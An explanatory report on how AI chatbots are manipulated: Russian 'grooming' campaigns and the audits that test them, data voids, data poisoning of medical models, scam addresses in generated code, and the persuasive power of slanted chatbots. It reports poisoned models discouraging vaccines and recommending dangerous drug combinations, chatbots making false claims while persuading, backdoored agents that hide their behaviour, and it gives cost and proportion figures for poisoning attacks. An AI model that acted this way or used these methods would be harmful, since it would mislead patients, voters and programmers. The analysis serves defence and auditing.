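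Some people involved in Russian propaganda have described a plan to influence AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who works as a propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* quotes leaked documents about shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. International Intrigue's newsletter article *How to poison a chatbot* cites a Bloomberg report on leaked papers from a Kremlin-linked unit. The papers describe creating 200,000 German web pages to influence AI sources.

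All of this is evidence of intent, and it comes from people who may want to look more effective than they are. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. To find out whether the plan works, researchers have to look at what chatbots tell users.

### Two audits, two answers

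NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three types of prompt for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally. A "leading" prompt assumed that the claim was true and asked for details. A "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.6%) repeated the false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

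One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Zelensky had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

The overall figure reveals little about ordinary users, because it averages three kinds of prompt and NewsGuard gives no separate result for each. A chatbot that failed on every malign prompt and on nothing else would also score 33%. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be careful. With only 15 claims, each one also accounts for almost 7% of the answers, so a different choice of two or three could have moved the result a good deal. (NewsGuard sells a service that helps AI companies block false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.)

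Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. To allow for random variation, they asked each question four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three were about widely debunked claims, and five matched obscure details in Pravda articles. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

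Seven weeks is too short for better models to explain much of the gap. The choice of chatbots may explain more, since Alyukov and colleagues tested only four of the ten brands in NewsGuard's audit. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, so the other six may have raised its average. Scoring probably explains some of the rest, because Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the false claim.

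Despite the low averages, results differed widely between chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which included them in roughly 30% of its 104 answers to these particular questions, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

### Data voids

All 34 Pravda links came from narrow questions, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the links result from data voids.

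*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a planted claim that chatbots repeated. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that it had killed a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen, whom they had invented. Journalists had no reason to write about a pilot who did not exist, so a search for the name led mainly to the false story, and several chatbots repeated it. By contrast, reporters had covered the massacre in Bucha in many languages, and all the chatbots that NewsGuard asked about it, except DeepSeek, correctly described it as a Russian atrocity.

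*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), an audit of chatbot citations by the Washington think tank FDD, notes that voids can also form on subjects that good newspapers cover, because the leading ones usually charge readers or block AI crawlers.

Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and grooming as competing explanations. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all sorts of questions. That test is demanding, because a propagandist does not need to outweigh existing reporting on events such as Bucha and can instead invent a story, such as one about a dead pilot, which creates a data void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that this one does, because the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

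These results are good evidence that publishing in volume is not enough for the network to displace well-reported facts. They give less support to the idea that the network is harmless, because its articles did reach users where there was little other coverage. It makes little difference to those users whether anyone targeted that lack of coverage deliberately.

### Wider tests

Later audits covered more languages, other Russian sources and far more questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research group ISD, collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, using questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% of the answers cited a source connected to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that leaned towards Russia and 24% for questions that demanded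 evidence for a fixed pro-Russian opinion. Only two of the links led to the Pravda network.

These figures count every citation, regardless of what the answer said about the source. Sources can also be hard to recognise from their web addresses. For example, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. Blocking RT's own site would not have excluded that copy.

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a study of one outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights organisation, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes how the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine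 uses dead soldiers in meat products, and wrote prompts about them in English, German and French for models from five companies.

Of the 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the foundation's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Miller (2026), the study's lead author, adds in the summary *AI Manipulation* that the answers cited the foundation's content through 437 different links, spread across a group of sites that made one source look like many.

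In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders directly asked chatbots for material from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has banned. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that these three chatbots supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, without always mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's chatbot complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. This may be a serious failure to apply the sanctions, but it is not a breach of content integrity, because users who request and receive RT material know its source.

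Also in August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to chatbots, which rejected about 75% of the false premises.

Greene and Shapiro (2026) published the largest of these audits, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. They built software that writes questions, some from documented Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model.

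Greene and Shapiro (2026) report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that fewer than 10% of the chatbots' answers aligned with the Kremlin's narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda. The rate was lower for questions based on news. When models presented the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time, but a fair number of answers left it unchallenged.

This audit addresses the main weakness of the earlier ones, where a handful of questions can decide the result. It is the best available estimate of how often leading chatbots repeat Russian propaganda about Ukraine. But an average over thousands of questions can hide a much higher rate on the few subjects that lack reliable reporting, which is where the smaller audits found most of their Pravda links.

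### Why the figures differ

The wording of a question has a large effect on the chatbot's answer. In the ISD investigation, the most loaded questions produced Russian state sources more than twice as often as neutral ones. A leading question is easier to fail because the chatbot only has to agree with the user. According to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post about the Demos study, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written leading prompts, and declined to release the full list.

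Users ask leading questions, especially after seeing a false story on social media, so it is reasonable to test chatbots with them. But averaging the results with those from neutral questions is a problem, because nobody knows how often users ask each kind.

Test results also depend on who picks the subjects. NewsGuard and Demos started from claims they already knew to be false, and those Demos used were also lurid. Their results therefore show how chatbots handle those claims, not what share of all answers contains propaganda. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports on a ranking of dozens of models by the Estonian Language Institute, which the Estonian government sponsors. The ranking scores models on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. An institute in another country might well choose other topics and get a different ranking.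 Greene and Shapiro reduce this problem by letting software generate the questions, although somebody still has to decide which propaganda and news it draws on.

The scoring rules can change an audit's result as much as the questions do. An answer can state a false claim as fact, repeat it with a caution, link to a propaganda site while debunking it, or fail to correct it. The table shows how the same answers score under a narrower and a broader rule in three audits.

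| Audit | Narrower count | Broader count |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 5.0% support the false claim | 12.3% support it or link to a Pravda site |
| Demos | 16.6% endorse the material or treat it as legitimate | 47.5%, adding answers that do not identify the source as sanctioned |
| NewsGuard | 33.6% repeat the claim, with or without a caution | 51.8%, adding answers that neither repeat nor debunk it |

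Greene and Shapiro separately measured how often chatbots repeated the Kremlin's view, failed to correct it, and cited Kremlin sites. The best model depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with it. A single combined score would have hidden these differences.

The evidence on whether the problem varies by language is mixed. In the ISD investigation, Russian state sources appeared in a similar number of answers in each of the five languages (9 to 12 out of 60), but all five have large news industries. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have a smaller supply of reliable text. NewsGuard also found worse results in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in the other languages it tested. Greene and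 Shapiro found a similar weakness outside propaganda, with every major commercial model doing much worse on questions about voting in the 2026 US election when asked in Spanish.

Finally, some audits test models that few people still use. Demos published its audit in July 2026, but the models it tested included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alyukov and colleagues had already tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model Demos tested and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished chatbot, which has its own ways of checking context. These are fair objections to applying the Demos figures to today's chatbots, but they apply less to the many products that other companies have built on older or cheaper models.

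### Search or training?

Many people who write about these audits assume that the propaganda got into the models' training data. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes Pravda articles as part of major chatbots' training data and cites NewsGuard's results alongside. NewsGuard contributed to the confusion because its report opens by describing an attack on the data that chatbots retrieve, but later explains grooming as the saturation of training data.

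The dates of some claims show that chatbots found them through search rather than in training data. One question in NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, asked whether soldiers of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. A chatbot answered by citing a Pravda article from 20 February. No developer could have collected that article, trained a new model on it and released the model in two weeks.

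A link to a specific article is also good evidence of search, though it doesn't show what the model would have answered without the article. Flyingpenguin makes this objection to the Demos study, which did not check whether the models had learned the claims in training. Miller presents the study as evidence about retrieval, and the hundreds of links support that reading, but a comparison with search turned off would have been stronger evidence.

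Flyingpenguin also questions the evidence that the foundation designed its pages for AI. Miller reports that 98% of the pages Demos examined gave AI crawlers permission to extract unlimited text. According to flyingpenguin, a common WordPress plugin adds the setting Demos relied on by default, and the same setting appears on Demos's own announcement of the study. If so, the setting is almost no evidence of intent.

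False answers without links are harder to explain. Two of the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited no sources, and both repeated some of the false claims. Gemini gave most of the false answers that Alyukov and colleagues recorded, but hardly any of the Pravda links. The claims in these answers may have come from training data, from other web pages, or from questions worded as if the claims were true.

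Auditors could test that last possibility by including false claims that they had invented and nobody had published. If chatbots accepted those as often as the Pravda claims, the network's articles would not be needed to explain the result. NewsGuard's published method does not include this comparison, so it is unclear how much of its 33.6% figure is due to planting.

Low rates do not prove that training data is clean either. A model does not normally link to the text that shaped its weights, so counting links cannot detect a learned claim. Direct questions can also miss a learned slant because of the audit gap. Testing for learned claims and slants requires access that outside auditors seldom have.

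Propaganda can also reach chatbots through Wikipedia, by both retrieval and training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that use Pravda sites as sources. A chatbot can retrieve such an article, and a developer who trusts Wikipedia can later train a model on it. Blocking the Pravda network's own addresses would not prevent either. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots no longer cited Pravda but still repeated Russian false claims, citing other propaganda sites instead.

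### Jokes and protests

Planted claims also come from sources outside Russia, and some of these cases show that exploiting a data void takes little effort. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. Chatbots found the claim through search and repeated it because no one else had published a ranking on the subject.

News coverage of the stunt filled the void. A commenter on the Schneier on Security post about it had just asked Grok the question. Grok named Germain as the champion but explained that the article was a deliberate fake and described the experiment. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the explanation that the chatbot no longer depended on the false page once it could find accurate ones.

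Germain wanted to expose a weakness, while the members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai also want to embarrass AI companies, and they plant false claims in bulk. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the forum started in January 2026 and has 45,000 subscribers, who post absurd false news in the hope that AI models will absorb it. One of their stories claimed that Trump caught rabies when Vice President JD Vance bit him. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* reports that for some time DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stated, when asked, that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. The error has since disappeared.

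The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, partly attributes the false story to poisoned training data, in an explanation written by an AI system. That cause is very unlikely, because the entry dates from 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death, and a search summary can use a new Reddit post immediately, without any training. The forum's posts may still end up in training data, where they would be contradicted by a vast amount of text about a living president.

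The story also shows a limit of the data-void explanation. Few people receive more news coverage than Trump, so there was plenty of reliable text about him. But reporters do not normally publish articles stating that a president has not died of rabies, so even a heavily covered subject can have a data void around a strange question.

### Selling through chatbots

Companies have a steadier motive to influence what chatbots say. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and arranging web content so that chatbots are more likely to find it, cite it and recommend what it describes. Miller counts more than 50 firms that offer it and cites an estimate of $1.01 billion for the market in 2025. Much of the work resembles ordinary search marketing, such as making product pages clearer. Some involves posting on Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, or editing Wikipedia.

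404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports a case with obvious health risks. Moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum for people who experiment on their own bodies, say that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up the posts. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) adds that marketing firms used AI agents to mass-produce the promotional posts.

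A seller who wants customers this month has to rely on chatbots retrieving its posts, and both reports name search products among the targets. Posts that stay online may later enter training data, but neither report shows that any have changed a model. Keeping them out of training data would require removing them before the next crawl, which is currently left to volunteer moderators.

This kind of marketing breaches content integrity when sellers disguise themselves. If the maker of Talvorin pays people to pose as satisfied patients on Reddit, a chatbot may report that patients recommend the tablet. This looks like independent experience to the reader, and a link to the forum makes it more convincing.

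Commercial planting may also be harder to notice than propaganda. Auditors can list false Kremlin claims and test for each one, but there are far more products to check than wars, and a recommendation for a mediocre peptide can't be proven false. The audits of Russian propaganda asked about Ukraine, so they could not have found such a recommendation. Miller warns that a state could easily use the methods GEO firms are developing for brands, but does not accuse the firms of working for governments.

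## What can go wrong for people who rely on medical advice or code from a manipulated model?

Medical advice and computer code from a manipulated model are riskier than most planted claims because people act on them. Most of the planted claims that auditors have found in chatbots concern wars, politicians and products, and believing one rarely causes immediate harm. In experiments, manipulated models have advised against vaccines and recommended dangerous drug combinations. None of these medical studies followed patients, so they do not show how many people such a model would harm. Outside the laboratory, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in 2024 by running a program that the chatbot had written.

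### False medicine in a training set

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, an open training set popular with developers. According to TechSpot, they picked 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and found more than 14 million references to them in The Pile. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in the data came from unmoderated web sources, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

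The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing articles containing false medical claims. They replaced genuine text with these articles, at first 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields, and trained new models on the altered collections. The models were small, with 1.3 billion or 4 billion weights. Clinicians then read passages from clean and poisoned models, without knowing which was which, and marked the passages that could harm a patient.

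The poisoned models wrote more harmful text about both the targeted topics and medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. Perhaps the fake articles taught the models a careless way of writing about medicine as well as particular claims, but this is a guess.

Alber and colleagues then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of all training tokens. In one test, Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 anti-vaccine articles, and harmful output rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that, with the same proportion of misinformation, over 7% of answers contained incorrect information. Both figures can be right, because the first is an increase and the second is a total rate, and they may come from models of different sizes. Estimating how many more patients would see a bad answer also requires the rate for a clean model.

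The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The arithmetic keeps the share fixed:

2,000,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 20,000,000 planted tokens

20,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 500 tokens per article

If the number of planted articles matters rather than their share of the collection, as Souly and colleagues found for simple triggered behaviours, the original 2,000 might be enough even in a larger collection. But a larger collection would also contain a greater amount of accurate text about vaccines, which could counteract the planted articles. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), which studied unsupported medical claims already present in open training sets, provides some evidence that share matters more. It found that models' tendency to repeat such claims followed the proportion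 of documents supporting them more closely than the number. This is only a correlation, and the proportion was of text on one subject, not of the whole collection.

The estimate covers writing the articles, not getting them into a training set. Alber and colleagues added their articles to the training set directly. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team's leader works, describes how an attacker might hide a fake article, such as a study claiming that surgeons can safely open a skull without anaesthesia, in a web page's invisible code. Visitors would not see the article, but it would still have to pass the developer's extraction tool and filters.

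### Checking each answer

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. As in the PoisonGPT and AutoPoison tests, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the questions may not cover the planted claim and models this small probably have little medical knowledge to lose. Rewording the prompts and training the models further on instructions did not repair them.

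Alber and colleagues therefore built a tool that checks a model's answers instead of the model itself. It picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the claims linking those terms against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. If the graph does not support a claim, the tool flags the passage. It runs on ordinary hardware in nearly real time and works with any model.

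The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages and missed about one in twelve. Roughly four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 85.7%.

False alarms would probably be much more common in everyday use. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the test passages were harmful. The accuracy above would then mean that the check also flags about a fifth of harmless passages. If 100 of a hospital chatbot's 10,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch 92 of them but also raise about 2,000 false alarms, and staff might soon learn to ignore its warnings.

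A knowledge graph can also be out of date or incomplete. It might contain nothing about a new tablet like Talvorin, so every claim about the tablet, true or false, would look unsupported. And if a pain-relief plan leaves out the warning about ibuprofen, there may be no false statement to flag.

### Retraining a finished model

Evidence on larger models comes mainly from fine-tuning. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, trained finished models on real patient notes paired with harmful advice. The advice discouraged vaccination or recommended a dangerous drug combination or unnecessary scans. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same kind of notes with normal advice. The table gives the share of patients for whom each copy made a recommendation.

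| Model | Vaccine: normal training → poisoned | Dangerous drug combination: normal → poisoned | MRI scan: normal → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

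The models behaved similarly with patient summaries from a different collection. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer models are no more robust than older ones. Their results are a little more mixed, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still recommended vaccines more often than their predecessors did after the attack. But the attack changed every model drastically.

Someone posting comments on the web could not carry out this attack. It needed many poisoned examples, and its effect generally grew with their share of the fine-tuning data. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. An attacker would need control of most of the data, as a contractor might have when adapting a model for a hospital. Someone republishing an open-weight model could go further and edit its weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted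 misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without harming its performance on other tasks.

The benchmark results are more persuasive here than in the Pile experiment because GPT-4o had real medical knowledge that poisoning could have damaged. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the copy that recommended dangerous drugs scored 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for the clean copy. The gap was larger on PubMedQA, a test based on research papers, where the poisoned copy scored 61.2% and the clean one 67.7%. But a hospital that bought the poisoned model would have no clean copy to compare it with, and 61.2% would not look suspicious.

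Some medical reviews overstate the evidence. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* reports success rates of 60% to 80% with only 250 to 500 poisoned samples, and lists them under clinical documentation and diagnosis. But its description of the experiments mentions standard language datasets, not clinical ones. The model sizes, 0.6 to 13 billion weights, also match those in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. Alber and colleagues' result therefore remains the more relevant guide to how planted web text could affect medical advice, although it comes from models far smaller than today's chatbots.

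### An invented eye disease

A Swedish experiment tested commercial chatbots with a disease that does not exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", which supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much screen time. The name was a clue to doctors that the disease was fake, because they use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

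The team published its first blog post about the disease in March 2024. It then posted two papers, one on 26 April and one in May, on a preprint server, which publishes studies before other scientists have reviewed them. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes obvious signs that the papers were a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up.

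Chatbots were describing the disease as real in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, but others were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Some scientists believed it too. Researchers writing about dark skin around the eyes cited one of the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper in March 2026. Smithsonian magazine points out that anyone who had read the preprint would have noticed it was fake. Chatbots were still giving inconsistent answers by then. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that the disease was probably made up, but a few days later it said the disease was real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better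 at giving accurate medical information.

It is impossible to tell whether each chatbot had learned about bixonimania in training or looked it up. The earliest answers, in April 2024, more likely came from search, because the first blog post was only weeks old and the first preprint was at most a few days old. These dates also suggest that the blog posts led to false answers before the preprints could. When a question named the disease, a chatbot might have made up a description to suit the name. That cannot explain why chatbots named the disease to people who had only described their symptoms, because the chatbots had to get the name from somewhere. By 2026, the pages had been online long enough to enter training data, so either route was possible.

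Bixonimania was a perfect data void, so the result does not apply to well-known diseases. Believing in it would do little direct harm, but someone whose sore eyes come from an infection could blame the computer and not see a doctor.

### Scam addresses in ordinary programs

Programs often contain web addresses because they exchange data with other services. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from November 2024 in which a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency on pump.fun, a legitimate trading site. ChatGPT produced code that sent the private key to the user's digital wallet to an address run by thieves. The user and ChatGPT went through several rounds of corrections before the code ran. Within 30 minutes, the thieves had emptied the wallet of about $2,500.

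To find out whether this was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues collected 28,570 pages from known scam sites that were still online. They had language models write programming requests that each page's content might answer, then gave these requests to four commercial models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, without web search. The models wrote more than a million programs. On average, 4.24% contained an address that at least one of three security services identified as malicious.

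That rate comes from requests that all started from a scam page, so it doesn't apply to everyday programming. The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious code, and gave them to seven models released in 2025. The share of requests that led to malicious code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for a DeepSeek model. Chen and colleagues describe this as a stress test because they had picked the requests for being dangerous. A quarter of the requests named a scam site, which could have led a model to copy the address. Without those requests, the range is similar, at 13.8% to 48.8%.

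Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's good result came from its filters, which blocked 40% of the requests. Among the requests it completed, 22.3% led to malicious code, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

The study does not show deliberate poisoning. Chen and colleagues planted nothing, and most of the scam pages may have been written only to deceive people. The models probably picked up the addresses from their training data along with other web content. They may also have generated a few plausible addresses that scammers happened to own. The November 2024 case is closer to poisoning, because the thieves had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. Chen and colleagues think this made both people and AI systems more likely to find it, but do not show that the thieves meant to target AI.

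The thieves' intention makes no difference to the person who runs the code, and it seems reasonable to call the result a breach of content integrity either way. A deliberate attack is also possible. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which planted files led code-writing models to suggest insecure code in contexts the attacker had chosen.

General safety filters barely helped. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check every address reduced its rate of malicious code from 50.0% to 29.4%. Chen and colleagues recommend a simpler check, in which the provider's software compares every address in a finished program with lists of known scams. They knew of no commercial model that did this. Such lists are also incomplete, and the models' output led the researchers to 62 scam sites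 that a major list did not yet include.

### Who is most at risk, and what helps

The user who lost $2,500 was especially vulnerable. Pump.fun offered no official way for programs to trade on it, so there was no genuine documentation to contradict the fake. The user then ran the code with a real key to a wallet that held money.

Patients can be just as exposed. Someone who asks a chatbot about a common painkiller can check the answer against the leaflet in the box and the pharmacist's advice. Someone with a rare disease may find only a few web pages about it, all repeating the same claim, and may take a drug on that basis. The wording of the question also matters. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, general-purpose models rejected unsupported medical claims in 85% of answers to direct questions about the evidence. But when asked how vaccines contain microchips, two older models gave an explanation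 as if the claim were true.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* notes that training sets are too large for experts to screen, so hospitals cannot rely on checking the data beforehand. It is more realistic to have a professional review the model's output when it is used, but some errors are easier to catch than others. A pharmacist would probably stop a dangerous drug combination. An unnecessary MRI scan is harder to catch, because even the normally trained copy of GPT-4o recommended one for 45.5% of patients. Only someone comparing many patients would notice that the figure had risen to 97%. Review also requires reading the material, which the scientists who cited bixonimania apparently did not do.

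*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests sending a model's least confident answers to clinicians. This should catch many hallucinations, since hallucinated answers tend to change when the question is repeated. It may miss planted claims, because a model that has learned a false claim well can repeat it consistently and with high confidence. It would be safer to choose answers for review by how much harm a mistake could do.

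Programmers can at least test code before trusting it, for example with an empty wallet on an isolated computer. But ordinary testing only shows whether a program does its job, and in the pump.fun case each correction brought the program closer to sending the key to the thieves. Programmers also need to check where the program sends data. Agents that run their own commands may leave no time for such tests. When researchers planted commands in the training data of such agents, the agents showed no sign of the problem during ordinary work, so it is safer for operators to require human approval before an agent uses a private key or contacts an unfamiliar address.

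## Do slanted AI answers change what people think?

Slanted answers about a politician, a policy or a product do harm by changing what people think, say or choose. Experiments published since 2023 show that one-sided AI text can do this, often without people noticing. The effect is large when a chatbot openly argues a case for several minutes, but very small when it slips the same case into everyday conversations. The researchers slanted most of their models with hidden instructions, so none of these experiments shows directly what a poisoned model would do.

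### Open argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

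The chatbots that offered the most facts, or what looked like facts, were the most persuasive. Telling a model to focus on information raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. But under this instruction, only 62% of the claims from a newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. Participants apparently responded to the amount of evidence and could not tell which parts were wrong.

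In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied voters during real campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked with a chatbot for three to five rounds, and about a third of the persuasive effect remained more than a month later. In the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the study did not test hidden influence.

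These chatbots made false claims despite instructions to stay truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the problem was worse when the chatbots supported right-wing positions, and suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models have learned. Someone could deliberately create such an imbalance by planting text in training data.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for it trusted the AI more. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead people, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.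 The instruction presumably works because the model's training data contained good evidence against the theory, so it might do little against a planted claim that nothing else in the data contradicts.

Chatbots can now persuade better than skilled people, mainly because they write more text, faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words in roughly 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly and moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. In another test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations. A planted slant that affects one sentence of an otherwise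 ordinary answer would lack the advantage of volume.

### Framing within a helpful answer

A chatbot can also influence people by choosing which considerations to mention, while appearing only to help. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Hidden instructions gave GPT-3.5-turbo a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. Participants knew they were using AI, but not that it might be biased.

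In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

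Fisher and colleagues found that the slanted and neutral chatbots differed in framing, but not significantly in the persuasion techniques they used. The conservative chatbot wrote more about security, for example, while the liberal and neutral ones differed most in how much they wrote about fairness and the economy. A fact-checker would have found little to correct, because putting safety ahead of equality is not a false claim.

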